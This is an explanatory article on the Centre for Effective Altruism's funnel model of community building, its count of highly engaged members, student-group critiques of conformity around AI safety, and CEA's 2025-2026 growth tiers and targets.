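# The funnel model of effective altruism and AI safety community building, and its critics

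## CEA's funnel and the count of highly engaged EAs, 2018 to 2022

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and then act on their conclusions. They give money and choose careers on that basis, and many work on global poverty, animal welfare or the risks from new technologies. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's conferences and supports its local and university groups. In *Stewardship*, CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026, Robinson and Howie (2025) describe this work as stewardship of the EA community.

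CEA borrowed the funnel model of community building from sales. In this model, many people enter at the top and fewer reach each deeper stage of commitment. For some years CEA also judged its programmes by how many people they brought to a deep stage, whom it called highly engaged EAs. University groups that introduce students to AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, use a similar pipeline, as do their funders. Critics argue that the count became a target in its own right, that the process selects for people who agree, and that it neglects research quality.

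### From the sales funnel to six levels of engagement

A business's funnel starts with many people who have some interest in a kind of product. Some of them read about one version of it, some of those buy it, and some buyers come back. When CEA adopted the funnel model, it explained that each stage needs different work. An interesting blog may bring visitors to a website, while people close to buying need answers to last-minute worries and an easy way to pay. A company with a good payment page but no visitors should work on the earlier stages.

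CEA saw one large difference between a community and a shop. Members of a community talk to one another, so the people already inside affect how far newcomers move through the funnel. CEA concluded that people at every stage need an accurate understanding of EA, because they will pass it on.

CEA (2018) announced the funnel that spring and labeled its stages using terms from a companion piece, CEA's *The Concentric Circles model*, which places the most engaged people in the innermost circle. CEA used "engagement" to mean a mix of three things that tend to go together: sympathy for and familiarity with the ideas, the share of their resources people devote to acting on them, and time spent with the community.

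| Level | Understanding | Commitment | Typical signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | None yet, though the ideas might appeal | None | None |
| Followers | Some core ideas, which seem plausible | No action yet | A couple of hours: the newsletter, one or two local events |
| Participants | A good grasp of the core ideas | Motivation to act | A couple of days: a trial giving pledge, an EAGx conference |
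| Contributors | Detailed, with some in-depth ideas | Willingness to make significant sacrifices | Weeks or months: the Giving What We Can pledge, an internship, running a local group |
| Core | Most ideas, with expertise in some | Most of their resources, and their career | A job at an aligned organisation, or a job taken in order to donate the income |
| Leadership | As for the core | As for the core | Leading a major EA organisation or the community's thinking |

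CEA's projects served different steps of the funnel. In its plans for 2021, CEA (2020) relied on student groups and introductory fellowships (discussion courses of several weeks, usually run by students) to bring people in. EA Global conferences, the online EA Forum and city groups were meant to keep people who had already committed and help them develop.

In 2018, however, CEA concentrated on the step from contributor to core. It thought many contributors were willing and able to work full-time on pressing problems, and wanted to help them build the skills and contacts to do so. In *Models of Community Building*, CEA judged that it could gain most by deepening the engagement of people who were already highly engaged. It modelled a person's impact as the product of resources, dedication and "realization" (roughly, how well the person uses what they commit). Because the factors multiply, an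 enormous value of one can make up for a modest value of another, and CEA thought some people might have many orders of magnitude more impact than others.

CEA used Bill Gates to illustrate the difference between engagement and impact. Gates had read and endorsed some of the community's research but had little to do with the community in person. CEA thought he had probably had more impact than nearly everyone in EA, but placed him outside the core because the circles were based on engagement. It still expected engagement and impact to be somewhat related, because dedication seems to be one of the things that determine impact. CEA's later uses of a count of engaged people all depended on how strong that relationship was.

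David Nash, a community builder, thought people were already forgetting the caveat. Agarwalla and Khandelwal, who drew on about 22 interviews with EAs considering or making a career change, recount his argument. He argued that people assume those who attend many events or work at EA organisations have more impact, and so plan events for people who are already involved. Nash suspected that the vast majority of people influenced by EA ideas are never active in this way, and that donation advice, career ideas or an introduction to someone in the same field might help them more.

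Nobody had the numbers needed to tell whether Nash was right. If the wider network has nine people for each person in the core, the core does more good in total only when its average member does more than nine times as much good as the average person outside it. CEA's belief that individuals differ hugely in how much good they do doesn't settle the question, because the people who do the most could be in either group, and Gates was in the wider network.

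Agarwalla and Khandelwal objected that the later stages of the funnel depend on what a person contributes to the movement, so anyone who plans with it will focus on people entering the movement and may miss what they do elsewhere. The funnel also shows only one path, straight to the core, which leaves out active members who may never get that far and people who leave. One interviewee, whom they call Daniel, retrained as a nurse practitioner, planned to give away half his income and had hardly any contact with the community. Another, Carla, had done technical AI research, found that it did not suit her and turned to mental health.

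They proposed to start from the individual, who discovers EA, learns, explores, makes a change and perhaps stays with it, by any of several routes. They conceded that this model is noisier and gives an organisation little help in deciding whom to support first, and that the funnel suits an organisation that is hiring. A couple of dozen interviews with people in or near a career change can show that some people take indirect routes, but not how common those routes are.

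### Counting highly engaged EAs

By the end of 2020 CEA was working higher up the funnel. It now focused recruitment on students, who have free time, flexible plans and openness to new ideas, though it acknowledged that they take a long time to have any impact and that their values may drift in the meantime. It wanted recruits to understand EA well and, on that basis, to take significant action, either by changing their career plans or by pledging to give 10 per cent of their income. It planned to interview them about what they had done and why. Everyone who met the standard would count equally, because CEA did not think it was well placed to rank people or careers.

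The target for 2021 was 125 such people. A reader calculated that the budget was about $20,000 per person and asked why CEA was aiming so low. CEA answered that most of them would need more than 100 hours with good material, plus a carefully considered career plan. It defended the cost by comparing it with the expected lifetime value of a Giving What We Can pledge, which it estimated at around $73,000.

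In November 2021 CEA published a definition of a highly engaged EA (HEA) as someone who is motivated in part by an impartial care for others, thinks very carefully about how best to help them, and takes significant action to do so, most likely through a career. Impartial means without regard to nationality, date of birth or species, except where these matter morally. CEA set "quite a high bar" for each attribute. Before counting someone, it either interviewed them or looked for other strong evidence, such as a job at an organisation with high standards and a strong connection to EA. Accepting such jobs as evidence favours people who work inside the movement, since a civil servant with the same motives would have needed the interview.

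CEA soon used the count widely in planning and reporting. A member of staff described HEAs per full-time staff member as CEA's "org-wide metric", and planned to use it to compare intensive support for a few universities with lighter support for many. CEA's campus team called the same ratio its "guiding star" and set a benchmark of at least eight new HEAs a year on each campus, which CEA reused for a later set of pilot universities. CEA hoped to have a dozen such campuses by 2024. At the benchmark rate, they would produce 96 HEAs a year, compared with the 125 it had hoped to recruit everywhere in 2021. CEA also applied the count to city groups, reporting in early 2022 that 36 per cent of HEAs had a funded group organiser in their city.

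Max Dalton, who then led CEA, favoured growth in HEAs of roughly 40 per cent a year for the community as a whole. He worried about faster growth because, as he argued in the comments on CEA's November post, some norms and ways of thinking, such as really questioning one's own beliefs, pass from person to person through junior jobs, internships and mentoring. If newcomers need a couple of years of this before they can train others, that limits how fast the community can grow. At 40 per cent a year, a community doubles in about two years, so at any time about half its members are still learning, one for each person able to teach. If it doubled every year, there would be three learners for each teacher. Dalton thought much slower growth would be no safer, since some of the problems might have to be solved within a decade or two.

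### The arithmetic of the Campus Specialist programme

Late in 2021 CEA launched the Campus Specialist programme, which would employ people for at least two years to build a "Campus Centre" at one of CEA's 17 focus universities. CEA had chosen these universities, among them Harvard, Oxford and Hong Kong University, mainly for the influence it expected an average graduate to have. Thirteen of them had a funded organiser that school year, up from six the year before, according to CEA's *Many groups metrics have grown by 100% to 400% in the past year*.

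In its recruitment post, CEA argued that a specialist could create tens of millions of dollars of value a year. It assumed that a year's work would produce ten highly engaged alumni, each adding $2 million of value a year over a 40-year career. It discounted future value at 20 per cent a year, which means dividing a sum by 1.2 for each year of delay. This gave a present value of around $80 million for the ten alumni, or $8 million each.

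Ten people at $2 million make $20 million a year. If the first $20 million arrives after one year, the whole stream is worth

$20 million × (1 − 1.2⁻⁴⁰) ÷ 0.2 ≈ $100 million.

If it arrives after two years, dividing by 1.2 again gives about $83 million, close to CEA's figure. CEA mentioned "some delay" before alumni do their most impactful work but didn't say how long.

When the $2 million a year starts matters far more than whether it lasts 40 years. At a 20 per cent discount rate, the first ten years supply about 84 per cent of the stream's value. If the payments start five years later, the total drops to about $48 million, and if they start ten years later, it drops to $19 million. Some delay is likely, since new graduates seldom start in senior jobs. The $2 million also rests on a rough estimate by 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, for people in "one of the most impactful roles",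 but CEA's calculation applies it to every highly engaged alumnus. A year earlier, CEA had compared much the same kind of recruit with a pledge worth $73,000, less than a hundredth of the new figure, though the two figures do not measure the same thing.

The estimate also depends on counterfactual impact, the difference a programme makes compared with what would have happened without it. CEA acknowledged that some of the ten would have found EA anyway, and expected adjusting for this to cut the value "several-fold". If only a third of them owe their path to the campus group, the value falls from $80 million to about $27 million (or from $100 million to $33 million, with the earlier start). That is still many times a specialist's starting salary, which in the United States was between $66,900 and $80,000 for someone without experience. But the count of HEAs doesn't adjust for counterfactual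 impact. A campus would still report ten HEAs if only one of them owed their path to the group, although its work would then be worth $8 million.

CEA's evidence for focusing on universities came partly from a survey by Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), the movement's main funder. In 2020 Open Philanthropy invited 242 people whom it or its advisers thought likely to have careers of especially high value for the long-term future, and 217 replied. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that respondents credited university groups with 65 to 75 per cent of the impact of all EA groups. They credited the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone with 40 to 55 per cent of the total.

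CEA quoted the figure for those four but left out that groups and discussion platforms together received only 10 to 20 per cent of the credit among the organisations, writings and groups on the survey's list. The four therefore had at most about 11 per cent of the total. Rose also warned that the data were mainly about success stories. They could include few people who had encountered a group and drifted away, so they cannot be used to work out how many successes a group would produce.

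A reader of CEA's November post proposed a better test. An organisation with 500 applicants for 250 places could accept the best 150 and draw lots among the next 200 for the other 100 places. Comparing those who won and lost the draw would show the programme's effect, at least on people near the cut-off.

### What a yes-or-no count hides

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. CEA cared about good done in the world and used the number of HEAs as a proxy for it. Once a campus has to produce eight HEAs a year, its organisers have reason to look for students who will qualify quickly, to steer them towards careers that an interviewer will recognise, and to lose interest in anyone who has already qualified. Some student organisers complained of related pressures in 2022 and 2023.

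Impact Academy ran Future Academy, a six-month course of workshops and coaching for 21 students and young professionals. It considered the HEA count but decided against using it. In *Description of primary metric*, Schmidt objected that the count scores each person as either 0 or 1, although a few people have vastly more impact than the rest. Schmidt also thought it put too much weight on engaging with the EA community rather than on doing good.

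Impact Academy instead scored each fellow's expected career contribution before and after the course, on a scale that runs up to 1,000, with negative scores for careers it thought harmful. It multiplied the change by the share of the credit it gave the course. A fellow who moves from 2 to 10, with 10 per cent of the credit going to the course, adds (10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8. The 21 fellows added a total of 22.8, and Impact Academy attributed most of that to about four people. It also surveyed the 30 best applicants it had rejected, and the final scores of those who replied were 40 per cent lower than the fellows'. Only 14 replied, and the selectors had already preferred the fellows, so the gap overstates the course's effect by an unknown amount.

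CEA's count of HEAs doesn't measure how much each person goes on to contribute. For example, two hypothetical campus groups each report eight HEAs for the year. In the first, all eight take junior jobs in important fields, which score 10 each on Impact Academy's scale, for a total of 80. In the second, seven take such jobs and the eighth goes on to lead a field, which scores 100, for a total of 170. CEA counts eight for both groups. An organiser in the first group with a free month could help a ninth student become an HEA, which would add one to the count and 10 to the total. Helping the most able of the eight towards a senior role instead might add 90 to the total but nothing to the count.

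A finer scale also has problems. Schmidt asked colleagues not to "Goodhart" the new metric either. The scores are based on surveys, projects and staff impressions, and one optimistic guess that a fellow will reach 1,000 would outweigh everyone else's results. When Open Philanthropy gave its survey respondents numerical weights, it stressed how much guesswork the weights involved and kept them private. Given these problems, CEA's refusal to rank people was reasonable, and a plain count is something everyone can apply.

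In autumn 2022 CEA asked organisers in its programme for new university groups how many of their members were highly engaged EAs (HEAs). The CEA team published the answers but said it was "quite skeptical of HEA as a good metric". Organisers interpreted the definition in very different ways and probably counted too many people, and the definition did not specify which significant actions mattered. These problems made the count unreliable, which is a weaker criticism than Goodhart's law. The stronger criticism would require evidence that organisers changed their work to raise the count. However, CEA's interviews had been the main protection against that, and organisers' reports on their own members provide no such check.

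### The closure of the focus university programme

By then CEA had closed the Campus Specialist scheme, the programme that had relied most on the count. It ended the scheme in 2022, along with the rest of its special programming for focus universities. The head of its groups team blamed a lack of focus, saying the team had tried in a single year to serve established groups at top universities, new university groups, and groups in major cities and countries.

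The new groups were happy, giving an average rating of 9.1 out of 10. Full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford were less satisfied, rating CEA's help 4.2 out of 7 on average and other organisations' help 5.1. CEA found weekly remote management calls less useful than it had hoped. It also feared that seeming to own the whole field discouraged others from experimenting, and it saw some evidence of this.

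CEA said that the decision was "not a signal about impact", and its stated reasons were consistent with this, since they concerned the support that organisers received and who was best placed to give it. CEA had expected the number of HEAs per staff member to guide such choices, but that ratio does not appear to have guided this one. Organisers at any university who wanted to be paid could now apply to a new Open Philanthropy fellowship, while CEA kept its programmes for new groups and for cities.

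## Student groups and the charge of conformity, 2022 and 2023

CEA's staff doubted whether organisers were counting HEAs correctly. Some students had a more serious complaint, that the groups were driving away people whom EA badly needed. Theo Hawking (2022) made that case in *Bad omens in current community building*, posted on the EA Forum in May. A year later, a former president of the Columbia University group described how he had helped create the agreement around him.

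### Who stayed away

Hawking, who writes under a pseudonym, began with five people who had not joined EA. One went to an introductory talk, liked the idea and took up a career that 80,000 Hours recommends, but felt that she could not half-join. Another raised objections in the first session of an introductory fellowship. The organisers thanked him but gave no satisfying answer, then built on the claims he had disputed. A third, a statistician who hoped to give away some of his income, called EA a cult and had probably never been to an event. A fourth worked on one of EA's causes and had never heard of a local event in her area of interest. Hawking was the fifth, and had known about EA for years before university. To Hawking, the local group seemed to be trying too hard when it offered a walk and career advice from a committee member, much as some student religious groups do.

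Hawking also objected to organisers who read introductory talks from a script, or who logged the details of private conversations in a contacts database without asking. One organiser admitted they would "kind of want to" play any series of moves that would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher. Several commenters thought the record-keeping was normal, since fraternities and student newspapers also track who turns up. One commenter, who organised for a group outside EA, kept such records too but asked permission first.

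Hawking blamed a loss of detail as strategy passed from the people who set it to the students who carried it out. The strategists pictured a larger EA that also reasoned well, but a student a year into university heard only that there should be more highly engaged EAs (HEAs) by the end of the year. HEAs are fairly easy to recognise, but an organiser rarely learns why someone left after one talk, and never meets the people who stayed away because they had heard EA was a cult.

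Two invented students show how Goodhart's law could then operate. Alice has met plenty of people with strange, persuasive ideas, so she disputes the assumptions and suspends judgement. Bob feels aimless and wants someone to tell him what to do, and he finds the arguments very convincing. An organiser whose job depends on producing ten more HEAs, the number CEA had assumed for a campus specialist, has good reason to spend the afternoon with Bob. That may be the right choice in a single case, but repeated across many groups it leaves EA with fewer people who find mistakes. Bob may also soon be running a group himself.

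Hawking accepted that counting HEAs made rough sense in AI safety, where one person working on the problem may be worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who only think it sounds important. But in government, a hundred civil servants who had seriously considered the ideas and would take a call from someone in EA might do more than one HEA. Hawking did not know which was worth more, and David Nash had raised much the same question about EA's wider network.

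Hawking claimed only to have seen "little traces" of groups losing their critics. The five people were picked because they had stayed away, so we cannot infer from them how many others did, or whether a different approach would have kept them. An organiser in Cambridge reported that, at a freshers' fair, people at a nearby stall overheard about ten groups of three call EA a cult after leaving the EA table. That is roughly 1 to 1.5 per cent of the 2,000 to 3,000 people who passed through. But many of those people may never have stopped at the EA table, so the share among those who did could be much higher.

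### Agreement and ability

A commenter called Linch made a different objection, that the count measured alignment, meaning agreement with EA's aims, while the people who achieve most within EA have both alignment and competence. A group that selects only for agreement does not select for ability, and might even select against it if Hawking was right about Alice. CEA's definition also required careful thought and significant action, so the count measured more than agreement, but it did not measure how good a person was at the work.

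Linch then said there was reason to worry less, because organisers he had recently talked to at Stanford, MIT, Harvard, Columbia and the University of Pennsylvania were "extremely aware" of the distinction and tended to target good research, jobs and new projects. He acknowledged that they might only be telling him this. He also thought the universities' admissions processes limited the damage.

Aaron Gertler, who had started Yale's group in 2014, said EA's leaders were obsessed with good reasoning and would gladly trade some alignment for it. Another commenter had found them less strict about reasoning when hiring community builders, where friendliness, productivity and familiarity with EA seemed to count for more. Gertler conceded that he had put it too broadly. A student group often has only one or two plausible candidates to lead it, and those who want the job may be sociable and enthusiastic.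 EA's leaders could therefore sincerely value independent thinking even if the person students met had been chosen for other qualities.

### The fellowship at Columbia

Dave Banerjee wrote *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023) after a year as president of Columbia EA. He had joined its introductory fellowship in his first year and loved it. Within three months the movement had flown him to San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat for longtermist community builders. Longtermists give great weight to people who will live in the far future. He went home a longtermist who put AI safety first, and it took him several months to "sober up".

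He described the fellowship week by week, and admitted to exaggerating. The first three weeks covered the chance to do good, how much charities differ, and animals. The fourth covered threats to human survival, the fifth longtermism and the sixth AI. In the seventh, participants said what they thought, and a facilitator might lecture anyone who criticised EA. The eighth sent them to conferences and retreats. He thought the people who stayed were those won over by weeks four to six. Those who preferred the first three weeks might wrongly conclude that EA had no place for them.

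In the last week of a fellowship he ran, Banerjee asked the five participants to name the most pressing problem. One chose climate change, two global health and two AI safety. He urged the two who had chosen AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships, but did not follow up with the other three.

Banerjee took it as a warning sign that neither of the two students had any background in AI. This is weak evidence, as commenters pointed out. Two students in five is little sign of groupthink, and few people would expect a student who put climate change first to have a degree in climate science. One commenter suggested asking whether the students could explain their reasons in their own words, which would have been a better test.

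### Persuasion or selection

Banerjee wrote that every highly engaged EA he knew had converged on AI safety, except some who already cared deeply about animals or had a strong background in biology. He doubted that many had done serious cause prioritisation, the work of deciding which problems most deserve one's effort. Much of his post attributed the agreement to persuasion under social pressure. But he also suspected that he was overrating the facilitators, and that people became highly engaged because their views were already close to EA's. Such a selection effect would explain the agreement without social pressure.

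A hypothetical example shows how strongly selection can shift a group's views. Suppose 20 newcomers join a group and ten of them already favour AI safety. If 60 per cent of those ten stay, and 20 per cent of the others, the group keeps six who agree and two who don't, so agreement rises from 50 to 75 per cent. A second round at the same rates, perhaps when members decide whether to go on a retreat, raises it to 90 per cent, though nobody has changed their mind. People who agree are three times as likely to stay, so each round triples the odds of agreement, from 1:1 to 3:1 to 9:1. Even if only four of the 20 held the view at first, three rounds would raise agreement to about 87 per cent.

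Persuasion could produce the same 75 per cent. If all 20 stay and five of the ten doubters change their minds, 15 of the 20 agree. An organiser who looks only at the current members cannot tell the two cases apart. To do so, the group would have to ask newcomers for their views in the first session and ask them all again at the end, including those who had left. Neither Hawking nor Banerjee had such records.

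Gentler retreats would reduce pressure but would not bring back the three students whom Banerjee never followed up with. An organiser would need to offer them a next step in global health or climate. Hawking suggested giving free pizza to people who quit a fellowship in return for their honest opinion. This would help with both problems, since they may have left because of pressure or because they saw no place for themselves.

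Students may also agree because the arguments are good. One commenter was not surprised that undergraduates who review other people's arguments mostly end up with the movement's most popular view. Another said that whether AI safety gets too much attention in EA depends on how strong the case for it is. Both points are fair, and neither Banerjee nor Hawking tried to show that AI safety was the wrong priority. Banerjee objected that too few members were working out their own priorities, though their groups told them to, and he proposed writing fellowships in which they would practice doing so.

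### Retreats and social reward

Banerjee's own experience is the best evidence for persuasion. At the retreat he heard almost everyone say that AI safety mattered most, and he knew too little to answer. Disagreeing would have made him stand out, and five days of conversation left no time to read opposing arguments. He argued that retreats "disable people's epistemic immune system", the defences that normally stop people accepting an idea too quickly. Afterwards, people in EA rewarded him socially for saying that he prioritised AI safety and expected him to explain himself when he stopped saying so.

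Banerjee also hosted a retreat for newcomers from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the University of Pennsylvania, but he felt that he had failed because he had not convinced any of them to take EA seriously. So a retreat does not reliably convert people, even when the host hopes it will. The retreat that changed Banerjee's own mind was for people who wanted to build the movement, and he had applied to go.

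Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's university groups team, replied in the comments. She called retreats "high-variance" but rejected the idea that they work mainly by lowering people's defences. She thought they gave students time to think about large questions and let them meet people who had acted on the answers. She had often felt out of place at her own first retreats, though she did not regret going, and she wanted everyone to have another community to return to. Another commenter, who had worked at CFAR, which runs workshops on reasoning, said CFAR had deliberately used the same intensity, but only to teach methods of thinking. This commenter became much less willing to continue the university programmes as they were after hearing that student retreats used it to promote a particular cause.

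Several people disputed the claim that agreement was socially rewarded. Two remembered senior figures taking them less seriously because they had agreed for sloppy reasons. Another had met the same scrutiny from senior people in the San Francisco Bay Area, but thought group leaders and fellow students were more lenient. If so, newcomers face less scrutiny, because they mostly see group leaders and other students.

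### Paying student organisers

Banerjee said he had received "an outrageous amount of money" to run the group, but did not give the sum. He thought the pay had not made him take the job more seriously, and that most organisers came from wealthy families and did not need it. He wanted to limit pay to students in need, cut it to about $15 an hour, or end it if a survey of organisers found no benefit.

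Open Philanthropy's fellowship for organisers offered American undergraduates $45,000 to $80,000 a year for full-time work, with proportionally less for part-time work. Most worked 15 hours a week or less. Assuming a 2,000-hour working year, the rate was $22.50 to $40 an hour. One commenter remembered campus jobs at Haverford College paying $9 to $10 an hour.

McCurdy pointed out that CEA did not run that fellowship. CEA did pay some stipends, but organisers now had to ask for them, and it held back part of the money until the end of the semester to check that they had done the work. She thought students should not expect pay by default, and CEA was considering ending the stipends. When she was a student, being paid had let her spend time on the group that she might otherwise have spent on part-time jobs, and she gave up the pay in her last semester, when she no longer needed it. Another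 organiser had at least doubled their hours after getting funding. Pay evidently led some students to do more work but not others, which supports Banerjee's first proposal, to pay according to need.

Pay could also encourage conformity. One commenter feared that organisers who expected more money for promoting AI safety would come to believe in it sincerely, to avoid the discomfort of promoting something they doubted. A former organiser elsewhere was "quite certain" that CEA would have funded them if they had pretended to prioritise AI safety. They had not tried this, so their belief does not establish how CEA made funding decisions.

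McCurdy described the selection quite differently. She said groups were most often turned down because their organisers agreed with EA's ideas without understanding them or the main arguments around them, and that interviewers tested this by putting counterarguments to applicants. CEA (2023), reviewing its summer's work, likewise reported that it rejected most unsuccessful applicants because they were not yet able or comfortable enough to discuss complicated EA ideas. This should screen out a Bob who has only learned the phrases, but it applies to organisers, and Alice would have left long before the interview stage.

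### How far the accounts reach

Banerjee knew Columbia first-hand and other groups through organisers at selective American universities. That autumn CEA's two mentoring programmes supported 81 groups, only 22 of them in the United States. An organiser at the University of Waterloo in Canada, whose group ran no introductory fellowship and paid nobody, recognised none of Banerjee's complaints. Members there worked on projects such as a cheap air purifier. The former organiser who had not sought CEA's money recognised nearly all of the complaints, and had left a group that "basically felt like an AI safety club".

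The two posts are not fully independent either, because Banerjee names Hawking's among the criticisms that changed his mind. He is most believable about his own conduct, since people rarely confess to mistakes they didn't make. His account shows that a well-meaning organiser did roughly what Hawking had feared, giving his time to people who already agreed. It would take a survey to find out how many other organisers did the same.

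### A separate movement for AI safety

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of EA's founders, also replied to Banerjee, saying that he too had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. He thought local groups made this pressure worse because they want to succeed, and new AI safety researchers are easier to count than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. He added that leading researchers were often much less certain than the mood of the community suggested.

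MacAskill mainly proposed that AI safety should have its own movement. Work on global health and farm animals had existed independently of EA, but AI safety had largely developed within it, and he feared it would end up "eating EA". If AI safety had its own institutions, EA could go back to asking how to do the most good and keep several answers open. He expected this approach to remain valuable even if AI progress slowed or the case for AI safety turned out to be wrong in important ways.

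One commenter objected that many people had come to AI safety through EA's principles and that it would be perverse to push them out. Another feared that people with different priorities would stop talking to each other. Separate groups would still involve selection, since a student who joins an AI safety group has presumably shown some interest in the subject, but the selection would be open because such a group does not present itself as neutral between causes.

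Campuses have since moved in that direction, though not necessarily because of his comment. *AI safety field building vs EA CB*, an organiser's reflections on a year of such work, reports that AI safety groups did better than EA groups at universities that had both. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a later essay on the movement's future, says that AI safety groups are often displacing EA groups.

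## CEA's growth targets of 2025 and 2026

While AI safety groups were spreading on campuses, CEA was trying to make EA grow again. Engagement with most of CEA's programmes had fallen in 2023 and 2024, after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor. Robinson and Howie built their strategy for 2025 and 2026 around growth, calling this "Community Building 101". To set targets, CEA made a new version of its funnel that sorts people by what they did in a given year.

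### How CEA sorts people into tiers

*CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) gives rounded counts for four tiers. The growth rates in this table are calculated from those counts.

| Tier | Actions that place a person there | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Exploring EA | Viewing three pages of CEA's introductory website, clicking a link in the newsletter, logging in to the EA Forum, attending an introductory event | 47,000 | 58,000 | 23% |
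| 3. Actively Involved with EA | Finishing an introductory fellowship or online course, attending an EAGx conference, reading 20 Forum posts and writing something there | 8,000 | 10,000 | 25% |
| 4. Committing to Impact | Attending EA Global, or being a highly engaged member of a university group that CEA supports | 3,900 | 4,900 | 26% |
| 5. Actualizing Impact | Holding a high-impact job after using CEA's programmes in the previous three years | 2,250 | 2,700 | 20% |

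Anyone who qualifies for a later tier also counts in the earlier ones. Only the current year's actions count, so someone who attended EA Global in 2024 but only clicked a newsletter link in 2025 would drop from tier 4 to tier 2. CEA doesn't collect the names of website visitors or people at introductory events, so it guesses how many of them it has already counted elsewhere.

For tier 5, CEA uses public LinkedIn data to find people who engaged with its programmes in the previous three calendar years and now hold a job it considers high-impact. A person who clicked one newsletter link in 2023 and took such a job in 2025 would count, even if they would have taken it anyway. Li and colleagues say they are not claiming that CEA caused these career changes. About 30 per cent of the tier's growth came from people who already had high-impact jobs and engaged with CEA for the first time. The measure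 leaves out donations, so it would probably miss a donor like Daniel, the nurse practitioner.

CEA thinks tier 5 mostly reflects its work in 2023 and 2024, because people need time to find jobs. But engagement was falling in those years, and CEA's best guess is that tier 5 grew by about 20 per cent in 2024 too. The number of people in high-impact jobs can evidently rise while CEA's programmes shrink, perhaps because other organisations also help people change careers. The 2025 figure is partly extrapolated, because a problem at CEA's data vendor cut off the data in November.

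### Growth in 2025 and the goals for 2026

CEA had aimed for growth of 7.5 to 10 per cent in each tier and reported 20 to 25 per cent. It based the targets on what its programme heads thought they could achieve, and did not try to work out how fast EA should grow. Vasco Grilo, a reader, pointed out that a 25 per cent rise is less impressive if engagement often swings by 10 or 20 per cent a year, and asked for data from more years.

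Because the tiers overlap, growth in a late tier also raises the earlier ones. Subtracting each tier from the one before it removes this effect. The number of people who stopped at tier 2 rose from 39,000 to 48,000, and the number who stopped at tier 3 from 4,100 to 5,100. Both grew by nearly a quarter, so counting the same people several times does not explain all the growth.

Much of the growth came from holding more events and advertising them better. CEA ran nine EA Summits instead of three, and attendance rose from 409 to 1,095. EA Global drew 28 per cent more people after CEA moved its East Coast conference to New York and sent more emails. The EA Forum hardly grew. CEA left its grants to city and national groups out of the model, partly because the data were poor, and thought including them would have lowered the growth rates somewhat.

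CEA's overall spending rose by only 0.4 per cent on a like-for-like basis. Costs fell by 7 per cent in tier 3 and rose by 3 per cent in tier 4. Tier 2 costs rose by 24 per cent, about as fast as the number of people, or by 59 per cent including marketing and communications. CEA argues that much of the marketing was meant to improve EA's reputation, but admits it can't cleanly separate the two purposes.

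For 2026 CEA chose a lower growth goal of 10 to 15 per cent, so that its staff could prepare for faster growth from 2027. The goal is 15 per cent for a new first tier of people who have heard of EA, 10 per cent for tiers 2 to 5, and at most 10 per cent for a new sixth tier of leaders. In *Building sustainable momentum*, Robinson and Howie (2026) say that CEA will concentrate from 2027 on the later stages, which they think best reflect good actually done. They acknowledge that CEA still needs better ways to assess its cost-effectiveness.

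### The pilot universities

CEA returned to intensive work with selected universities in July 2024, two years after it closed the Campus Specialist programme. Its pilot began with 15 organisers at Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. CEA gave each organiser a mentor before the academic year started and held a planning retreat in Boston. By June 2027, it wants at least ten groups to have at least eight highly engaged graduates each per year, the same number as its old benchmark, which used a different measure. It also wants at least 50 students a year in each group to finish an introductory fellowship.

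| Pilot university groups | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees at introductory events | 205 | 638 | 211% |
| Fellowship graduates | 113 | 235 | 108% |
| Highly engaged members | 36 | 84 | 133% |
| Fellowship graduates per 100 attendees | 55 | 37 | |
| Highly engaged members per 100 fellowship graduates | 32 | 36 | |

Li and colleagues report growth of 209 per cent for fellowship graduates and 233 per cent for highly engaged members. They seem to have divided the new count by the old one and forgotten to subtract 100 per cent. The same mistake probably explains the 135 per cent growth they report for highly engaged members at the other university groups, where the count rose from about 200 to about 275, an increase of about 38 per cent.

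The counts do not follow one set of students, so the last two rows of the table are not conversion rates and do not show that the groups got worse at turning attendees into fellowship graduates. Someone who came to an introductory event in autumn 2024 might finish the fellowship in spring 2025, and a highly engaged member may have joined years earlier. CEA also revived several groups during the year, including Stanford's.

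In a hypothetical group, half of all attendees finish the fellowship. Half of those who finish do so in the calendar year they first attend, and the rest do so the next year. If 200 people first attend in 2023 and 200 in 2024, the group has 100 graduates in 2024, 50 from each year's attendees. If 600 people first attend in 2025, it has 200 graduates that year, 150 from the new attendees and 50 from those of 2024. The ratio of graduates to new attendees falls from 50 to 33 per cent, although half of each year's attendees still finish. To learn the real rates, CEA would have to track how many of one year's newcomers eventually graduate.

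The 84 highly engaged members may not meet the target of eight per group, or 80 across ten groups, because the target is for new highly engaged people each year, while the 84 may include students from every year of study. If they were spread evenly over four years, about 21 would graduate each year, or two per group. The 235 people who finished fellowships in 2025 were a little under half of the 500 that ten groups would need.

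CEA asked organisers not to "naively optimize" for these numbers and said it might change them. It acknowledged that organisers had been overzealous in the past, but thought groups were now "pretty far from that world". When CEA announced its wider growth strategy, McCurdy, who leads its growth work, told organisers not to change their plans because of it. She still advised them to advertise widely at the start of a semester and then concentrate on the people who took the ideas most seriously.

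### Besceli's argument

Harri Besceli had spent several years on the receiving end of numbers like these. He managed CEA's Community Building Grants, which pay the organisers of local groups, from 2018 to 2021, and later worked at the EA Infrastructure Fund until March 2026. Two months after leaving, Besceli (2026), in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, argued that growth was damaging what CEA wanted to grow. His argument about the funnel can be set out in five steps:

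1. Funders judge organisers by how many members take jobs that the funder considers high-impact.
2. Organisers who need the money therefore have a reason to steer members towards those jobs.
3. People who already share EA's conclusions are easier to engage than people who share only its principles, so efforts to increase engagement strengthen selection for agreement.
4. A community treats a question as open only if its members can reach an unexpected answer and still belong.
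5. So "How can I do the most good?" is no longer really an open question in EA.

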